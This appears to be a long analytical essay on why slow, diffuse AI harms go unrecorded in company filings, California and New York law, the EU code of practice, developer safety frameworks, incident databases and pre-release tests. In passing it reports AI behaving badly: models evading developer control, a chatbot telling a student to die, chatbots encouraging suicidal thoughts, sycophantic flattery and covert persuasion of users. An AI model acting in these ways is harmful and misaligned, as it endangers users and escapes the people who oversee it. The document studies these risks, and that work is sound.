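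Acute hazards can lack an owner too. In the same issue of Risk&Regulation, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins writes about the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The tower involved had released flammable vapor six times in the preceding ten years. BP judged its managers partly on injury statistics, which mostly reflected slips, trips and falls, so frequent minor injuries drew attention away from the risk of a rare catastrophe. Safety experts at head office wrote standards but could not make site managers follow them. But the explosion led to inquiries that pieced this history together.

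### A test with AI companies

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI companies disclose harms that nobody can easily make them pay for. American securities law requires public companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company's filings should therefore mention a harm to other people if it is likely to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company.

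The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it had done so by its next regular filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

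In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of the first type of risk in its filings, but it did not mention the second type there before or after the incident.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned most of the labels and had to support each with a quotation. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the model and a human was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. A second model independently labeled a tenth of the incidents, and its kappa with the first model was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but as low as 0.66 on who had deployed the system. Both models come from Anthropic and may share some mistakes, so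 the human checks are better evidence that the labels are right.

For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor afterward. For system failures, in which AI makes errors, malfunctions or has its security breached, companies had disclosed the type of risk in 62% of cases beforehand and 67% by the next filing. For social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power, the figures were 1% and 2%.

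A company that lists only a few risks will match some incidents and miss others by luck. To see how much luck could explain, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. After shuffling, an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms counted as disclosed beforehand, so chance cannot account for the 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed 66% of its system failures beforehand and none of its social system harms.

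Incidents rarely prompted the companies involved to disclose new types of risk. When a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so by the next filing only 9% of the time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have had much more influence. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, 94% were in 2023 or later. The share of all incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96% in the period since the start of 2024.

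Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in who can hold a company to account. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, seek compensation or stop using a service. Disinformation harms the public as a whole, so it rarely gives any one person a claim. An Illinois case over face recognition fits this explanation. Each user's loss was small, but state law let people sue, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled for $650 million. Meta shut the feature down eight months after a court approved the settlement.

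The explanation is plausible, but some of the results fit it only loosely. Only 63 of the 169 social system harms fell on society as a whole, and filings missed nearly all of the others too. The Turkish news outlets, for instance, were easy to identify, though they may have had no legal claim. The study did not measure claims or costs. Filings have also begun to cover some harms spread over a group. Before 2024, they missed 85% of incidents in which discriminatory or toxic output demeaned a group of people, but since then they have missed only 3%.

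The size of the gap depends on how closely a filing has to match an incident. The researchers repeated the comparison with broader categories:

| What counted as disclosure | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 broad domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

The broader categories probably count too many warnings as matches, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. But even the 24 types are broad. Almost half of the matches the researchers checked rested on general statements, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Such a statement can cover many different system failures, which makes those failures easier to match.

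The filings exist to inform investors, so a company that leaves out a harm to the public may still be complying with the law, and may be tracking the harm internally. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar emphasis on business risks in more than 30,000 filings from all industries. The share of companies that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and the most common were legal and competitive risks.

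Allmendinger and colleagues could study only companies that file with the US regulator. Five of them accounted for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI was not in the sample, although it was linked to more incidents than any sampled company except Alphabet.

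## What AI risk lists include and leave out

Companies use securities filings to warn investors about risks to the company. Other AI risk lists cover harm to the public, and they differ mainly in what people must do about the harms listed. Some require developers to test for a harm, report it or hold back a product, but nobody has to act on a harm that appears only in a research catalog.

### California and New York

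California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

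These duties cover only what the law counts as catastrophic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy, gives the definition. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the harm must come from a "single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

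- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose an AI agent with no human oversight could steal $1.2 billion from one bank in an afternoon. The law would require a large developer to assess that risk. Now suppose thousands of unconnected agents could steal $50 each from 100 million people over a year. The developer would not have to assess that risk, even though the total is $5 billion, because each theft is a separate incident. If one gang ran all the agents, a court might treat the thefts as a single incident, since the law does not define the term.

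Most slow harms would also fail the conduct test. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and errors in its answers kill one in 100,000 of them each year. That is 1,000 deaths, or 20 times the law's threshold, but they don't result from a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers. Some acute accidents fail this test too. If a model miscalculated doses across a hospital network and killed 60 patients in one day, the deaths would probably not count, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped human control.

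The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains how legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded losses in share value. Under the last change, a faulty trading program that wiped $50 billion off share prices in an afternoon would cause no "damage" as the law defines it.

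Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, which suits accidents but not slow harms that have no specific date.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend whether to update them. The legislature did not ask it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the review could change which companies the law covers without changing which harms they assess.

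New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same requirement of a single incident, but developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. A new state office will publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act, so it could propose a broader definition.

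### The European Union's longer list

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice. More than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

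The part of the code on severe risks is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It names four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must always assess these four risks and are also expected to identify others, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. To identify the others, a company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power, so the list can include slow harms.

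The company then decides which of the listed risks are "systemic". A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. It must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Many slow harms could be excluded here. Suppose people who confide in a chatbot for hours a day gradually lose touch with their friends. A company might list this as a risk to public mental health. But if a two-year-old model has the same effect, the company could argue that the harm is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and remove it from the list. The harm might still affect millions of people, because it depends more on how many people use chatbots than on how capable the newest one is. Under the code, a risk that grows with a model's reach has one of six "contributing" characteristics,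 but reach alone does not make the risk systemic.

If a slow harm does qualify, the company has to estimate its probability and severity, set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, and keep the model off the market unless the risk meets them. These criteria are normally based on what the model can do, but for risks other than the specified four, companies may use different criteria if capability is a poor measure. Reports of serious incidents must give start and end dates, or the best approximations, so they can describe harm that built up over months.

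The code also requires companies to monitor their models after release. At a July 2026 meeting, the EU's AI Office presented ways that usage data could support assessments of systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Companies need only publish summaries of their assessments, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often companies have identified a slow harm as systemic.

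The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the third draft of the code moved fundamental rights from the core list of risks to a category that companies need to address only if they find a risk of that kind. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot know all the later uses of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should be responsible. That reasoning makes sense for a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants, because the business that sells the tool can test for discrimination. It works less well for a harm spread across thousands of products, because each business sees only its own customers.

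### What developers' frameworks cover

Most leading developers have also published a frontier safety framework, which explains which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A typical commitment is to add security measures and restrict access if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, and usually not on how many people use it.

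Bengio and colleagues summarize the risks covered by 12 companies' frameworks. Counting the entries gives the following totals:

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Loss of control, autonomous action or automated AI research | 9 |
| Manipulation | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Lost jobs, weaker institutions or damage to shared knowledge | 0 |

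The frameworks from Google DeepMind, G42 and NVIDIA cover manipulation. NVIDIA's also includes unlawful discrimination "at scale", which could be a diffuse harm. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 to add harmful manipulation, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) or a model's ability to copy itself. Manipulation is the closest of these to a slow harm, because a small shift in the beliefs of millions of people would be both diffuse and societal. But the European code defines it as a "strategic" distortion of behavior or beliefs. A chatbot that flattered all its users and left each of them a little more confident in their mistakes might have a similar effect on public debate without anyone having planned it, and it is unclear whether the definition would cover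 that.

Coverage has also shrunk in places. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version does not.

The frameworks also leave out some harms with identifiable victims. Bengio and colleagues give unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent as examples of prominent risks that receive less emphasis. Most of these lists therefore seem to include a harm, even a sudden one, only if it could be catastrophic.

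*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They reflect written commitments, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. They are also a poor guide to how many kinds of harm a framework covers, since Cohere came last even though its framework is one of the few that deal with ordinary use. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment.

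Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Cohere was an exception, excluding nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the methods for studying their likelihood immature. No company scored above 10% on commitments to look for new kinds of risk. If a framework omits a slow harm, the company has usually not committed to any process that would find it.

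OpenAI and Meta published tests for deciding which risks to include. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is irremediable. The damage that leaded gasoline did to children's learning would have met this condition, but it would not have counted as measurable in 1925.

Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense if a company has to set a threshold for it. But the requirement can be circular. A company has little reason to develop a measurement for a risk that is not in its framework, and the risk then stays out of the framework because nobody can measure it.

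### What researchers list

Researchers' lists are much broader. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024. By early 2025 it contained 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. The team sorted each risk by its cause, including whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional. They also sorted the risks into seven subject areas, such as misinformation and privacy.

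Two of the seven areas contain many slow harms. One covers socioeconomic and environmental harms, including concentrated power, greater inequality, worse jobs and pollution. The other covers overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency. Together, the two areas contain about a quarter of the entries. That share measures how often the source frameworks mention such harms, not how likely or serious the harms are.

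The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has a chapter on systemic risks, with sections on the labor market and human autonomy. It uses "systemic" more broadly than the European code does, to include risks that aren't specific to the most advanced models. But the report is narrower than its 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It now concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves broader concerns to others, such as a scientific panel set up by the United Nations.

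Governments initiated the report to inform their decisions, but it makes no policy recommendations, and listing a harm in it does not oblige anyone to act. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies' usual approach of layering safeguards mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks. For example, an output filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon cannot prevent a fall in wages caused by millions of acceptable answers.

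### Comparing the lists with recorded incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared researchers' concerns about AI with those of developers and with recorded incidents. To identify developers' concerns, they collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a short document that describes a model and, ideally, its limitations.

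Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. An AI model, GPT-4o, extracted 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates, from the remaining sections.

The researchers then used the repository's seven areas to compare these mentions with the 967 risks in the repository and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. GPT-4o classified the mentions and the incidents, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, so small differences between the percentages may not mean much.

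| Area | Developers' model cards | Researchers' repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

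Rao and colleagues report that the broader social risks researchers emphasize account for fewer than 15% of incidents. This figure seems to include privacy and security, which make up 8%. Without them, the remaining social risks account for about 6% of incidents, compared with 25% of the risks in the repository.

The simplest explanation is that researchers exaggerate these risks. They may find it easy to write about inequality or human agency in general terms, without showing that a particular system caused harm. Developers, who know their models well, rarely mention such risks.

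But the model cards are weak evidence for this. Each card describes one model, often a slightly modified version of someone else's, and its writer has little reason to discuss the model's effect on national employment. A manufacturer of one refrigerator model in 1975 would not have mentioned the ozone layer in the instructions either, even though the warning about CFCs was already public.

The other explanation is that the incident records cannot show these harms well. Rao and colleagues favor this explanation and call the researchers' emphasis forward-looking. They note that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace and less likely to make the news. They do not test this explanation, but there are good reasons to think the records understate slow harms.

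One reason is that the database counts each incident once, whatever its size. Its second entry is about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Suppose reporters cover 95 frauds that each cost one person $1,000, and five AI systems that each put 2,000 people out of work. Job losses would make up 5% of the incidents but account for 10,000 of the 10,095 people affected.

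The percentages also measure different things. When 18% of the entries in a repository concern socioeconomic harm, that is a share of the risks listed, not a prediction that 18% of incidents will involve such harm. A thorough list of dangers at sea might have as many entries for tsunamis as for slippery decks, even though sailors slip far more often.

The low share of incidents is therefore poor evidence that researchers are wrong about slow harms, though it doesn't support their view either. The incidents would look much the same whether or not AI were gradually weakening people's judgment. Finding out whether it is would require other data, such as employment records or repeated tests of people's skills.

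The comparison is more informative about harms that make the news. Malicious use and misinformation together account for 35% of incidents but only 23% of the risks in the repository and 14% of those in model cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Many of these harms have identifiable victims, yet they get too little space in the repository relative to their share of incidents, while slow harms get a great deal. One would expect the opposite if people simply failed to think of slow harms.

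### Which kind of missing this is

For AI, the main problem is the second of the four ways to miss a harm, in which somebody thought of it but it did not go on a list that requires companies to test or report. Researchers have often named concentrated power and effects on jobs and human autonomy, so a lack of imagination cannot explain why developers' frameworks and the two American laws leave them out. There may be other slow harms that nobody has imagined, and comparing existing lists could not reveal them.

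Harms left off these lists can easily go unmeasured. Developers hold much of the data on how people use their models, but outside the European code, none of these lists requires them to look for slow harms in it. Academics can still study the effects, usually with less data.

California's SB 53 is meant to deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, so leaving out slow harms is not a failure by its own standards. Whether its scope should be that narrow is a separate question. The European code has a wider scope, which explicitly includes risks to society as a whole. If a company that has signed the code never considers those risks, it has missed something on the list it agreed to use.

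## What AI incident records and tests can and cannot detect

People can check whether AI is causing a harm by looking at records of what has gone wrong since a system's release and at tests the developer ran beforehand. Both can miss a slow harm even when everyone agrees that it belongs on the list of AI harms.

### How a harm becomes an entry

In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. A larger collection run by the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards". These counts come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

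An entry in the AI Incident Database usually begins when somebody reads a news article about a harm and submits it. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 84% came from just 123 named people. An editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to answer:

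1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

For the third question, editors ask, as a court might, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

The first question excludes many slow harms. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot's heaviest users have become lonelier over two years. The study identifies no specific event, so the editors would file it as an "issue". The database added this category in 2022, after a backlog built up of reports that did not qualify as incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) called the existing definition of an incident "eventy" and defined an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The category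 can therefore include harms that have never happened as well as harms that millions of people already suffer but that only statistics reveal.

Some gradual harms qualify as incidents. A lawsuit over a discriminatory hiring system can count as an ongoing incident if it identifies particular decisions. An influence campaign can count if its operators and targets are known, and editors can then list the reliability of public information as what it harmed.

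As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The two collections differ as follows:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near-harm event that involves an AI system | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm |
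| Category for possible future harm | Issue | Hazard |
| Main source | News articles that people submit | Clusters of news articles about the same event |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |

The OECD's definition is broader, because a "circumstance" that "indirectly" leads to harm could easily be a slow one. But its collection method favors events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups articles about the same event and adds further articles for up to four days. Later articles are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor does include stories about general trends. But a slow harm that journalists revisit every few months would appear as several unconnected entries, dated by when journalists wrote about it rather than when people suffered it.

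Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as a cause, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. The chances of passing each filter multiply. If a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each one, about 53% of such crashes will become entries. If a slow harm has a 30% chance at each, only about 0.07% of cases will, which makes the crash more than 700 times as likely to become an entry.

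Those percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because there is no full list of AI harms to compare with the databases. Mengesha and colleagues judge that sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers are the most likely to be recorded. One of their examples of the least likely is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes until the company eventually replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern.

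### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed someone under 18. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a collection called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers sorted most of the incidents by the harm to the child:

| Harm to the child | Incidents |
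|---|---|
| Dignity, identity and how others depict the child | 475 |
| Psychological harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy | 135 |
| Physical harm and health | 85 |
| Privacy and security | 75 |
| All other types | 40 |
| Too little information to say | 112 |

Sexualization and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents in the top row, a third of the whole collection. In one case, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users' own well-being would not have protected them.

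The researchers also recorded the main failure behind each incident. In 779 cases it was how people or organizations deployed the system, and in only 196 it was the model's own behavior. At a high school near Baltimore, for instance, a weapons detector made an ordinary error, mistaking a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student because nobody had checked the alert first.

Jiao and colleagues counted 316 incidents of sexualization and 79 of compulsive use, the largest type of psychological harm. They warn against concluding from these counts that sexualization is about four times as common, because dependency and subtle persuasion "accumulate privately and rarely generate a discrete reportable event". Their codebook also had types for children becoming desensitized and for the public losing trust in information, but no incident fell into either.

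This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because it defined an incident as a discrete event or episode that had become public. The 79 incidents show that slow harms are sometimes recorded, probably when they lead to something journalists can report, such as a lawsuit, a regulator's decision or a death.

A 14-year-old boy talked to a chatbot on Character.AI for several months, became attached to it, and killed himself in 2024. Jiao and colleagues recorded the harm as loss of life and the failure as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. If another boy had talked to the chatbot in the same way for as long and only lost touch with his friends, the harm would probably not have been recorded.

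### Why more incidents can mean safer systems

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because more people use it every year. The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = uses × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded harmfully when Americans told them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. By their estimate, 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations were harmful in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million were in 2025.

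The table scales those estimates down to 100 conversations in the first year. The last two rows are invented to show what extra press attention could do.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 300 | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 60 | 100 | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 44% lower |
| Share of harmful conversations that get recorded | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 times as high |
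| Database entries | 3 | 20 | 6.7 times as many |

Each conversation had become safer, but 40 more conversations had gone badly. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think chatbots had become much more dangerous, and someone who saw only the third row might think the problem was going away. A developer needs the rate to decide whether its safeguards work, while a health service needs the total to plan for patients.

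The real estimates are rough. No public source gives the number of such conversations, so the researchers started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that figure to all American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of successive models, using 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year.

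OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations. Ordinary ones probably went better, so 4 million is likely too high. The trend is more reliable than the totals if the error was similar in both years. But when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave only 59% of the weight to use rising while harm per conversation fell, 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to both rising.

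The incident databases helped little with this question. Removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD monitor's results left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

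The choice of denominator also matters for cumulative harm. Suppose a typical user has 10 conversations in the first year, 6 of which go badly, and 30 in the second, 10 of which go badly. The rate per conversation falls from 60% to 33%, but the number of bad conversations per person rises from 6 to 10. If the damage builds up, the second year is worse for that user. Mengesha and colleagues' method lets an analyst count people instead of conversations, but the analyst has to choose to do so and find the data.

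Often there are no such data. Attempts to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams in the same way gave the result "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues also accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports to capture. They say that measuring these harms will take surveys and data from the companies, but their method cannot discover a harm that nobody has thought to ask about.

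### Why a good answer is not evidence about months of use

Before a release, developers mostly test a model by giving it prompts and scoring its replies. A model that gives acceptable replies to 9,990 prompts out of 10,000 scores well. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that such a result is weak evidence about the effects of sustained use. They call this problem "trajectory neglect", meaning that assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

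The main example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a reasonable interpretation and breaks no rule, so an evaluator who looked at it alone would approve it. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

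Testing one session cannot show whether small changes in a user build up over many conversations, just as examining one refrigerator could not show how far CFCs would build up. The total depends on how much of each change lasts. Suppose each daily conversation makes a user 0.1 points more distrustful on a 100-point scale. After 300 days, the total is 30 points if the changes are permanent, but only 0.2 points if half of the accumulated change fades by the next day.

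Real effects are unlikely to add up this simply. Li and colleagues point out that the order of events can matter, since a request for personal information may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. A later reply can also undo the damage from an earlier one. A test with several turns still misses these effects if the evaluator scores only the last answer.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) add in *Affective AI Safety* that people may not notice long-term changes in themselves. Someone who gets used to a companion that is always patient and agreeable may start to find ordinary friends difficult and think the friends are the problem. Their baseline has shifted, as it does for people who get used to declining fish stocks, so a survey that asks users whether a chatbot has harmed them could miss the harm.

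Training, like testing, can miss delayed harms. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two replies, then train the model to produce replies like the preferred one. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards whatever pleases someone immediately. Suppose one reply encourages a user to send an angry resignation letter, and another suggests waiting a day. If the first feels more supportive, it may be chosen, and nobody asks the user a month later how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress toward the user's goals.

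*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving users established questionnaires on loneliness, dependence and mental effort over long periods, and linking the answers to records of their conversations. A single mention of depressive thoughts, for example, means something different from mentions that become more frequent over several weeks. Researchers might also be able to estimate a person's state directly from what they write, which would be cheaper, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be badly biased unless validated.

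Li and colleagues suggest using simulated users to test how an assistant behaves over a long history, such as whether it becomes steadily more certain about something unresolved. But a simulated user's distress is not evidence that a real person would be distressed.

All three proposals are arguments for collecting evidence, and none shows that sustained use is harmful on the whole. Li and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that a change in a user can be an improvement. In response to the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, they propose matching the evidence to the product, so that a companion app would need much more than a tool for a single isolated task.

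Privacy is a harder problem because detecting a gradual change requires keeping and analyzing months of intimate conversations, which creates its own risk. Li and colleagues recommend consent, short retention and collecting as little data as possible, but each of these makes a slow change harder to find.

### OpenAI's test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance on AI, a slow harm, to its standard baseline safety tests. It already had tests for suicide, and it also added other mental health emergencies.

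OpenAI had been under pressure to act, and families had already begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and listed safeguards in long conversations as something to improve. As in other creeping crises, identifiable tragedies seem to have drawn attention to a problem that was developing more slowly.

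OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results of a test in which an AI model checks whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The share of replies that broke the rules fell from 49.3% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 2.4% for the October version. OpenAI cautions that these error rates are not representative of average use.

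That is a large improvement in what the model writes, but the test does not measure how many people depend on ChatGPT, because no users take part in it. A model could avoid every forbidden reply and still be so pleasant and available that some people talk to it instead of their friends.

OpenAI later began to test responses across multiple conversations. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. Such tests come closer to covering a history of use, but they still score the model's responses and do not track what happens to the user.

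### What longer studies have found

Researchers have also followed real users over time. Li and colleagues describe a four-week randomized study in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignment made no significant difference to the outcomes measured, which included loneliness and time spent with others. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it could not show how they would have fared without one.

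A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives more support to the worry. Repeated use of sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily, changed how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. But in a week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions made people feel less lonely just after using them.

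Both findings can be true, because a person could feel better after every conversation and still find friends less rewarding after three weeks. A study that measured only how people felt at the end of each session would detect the first effect but not the second.

The benefits can also be smaller than users expect. Anderson and colleagues cite a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people readily took personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve.

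The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted 3 to 12 weeks. That is long for an experiment, but many people have now used chatbots for years. Some participants drop out, and the rest may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them. Volunteers may also differ from the people most at risk.

None of the five studies on that list was about whether people lose skills. Some of the best evidence on that question is observational. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the comparison was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the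 workload could also explain the drop.

The longest experiment on political persuasion by AI is evidence against the worry that chatbots gradually shift people's views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

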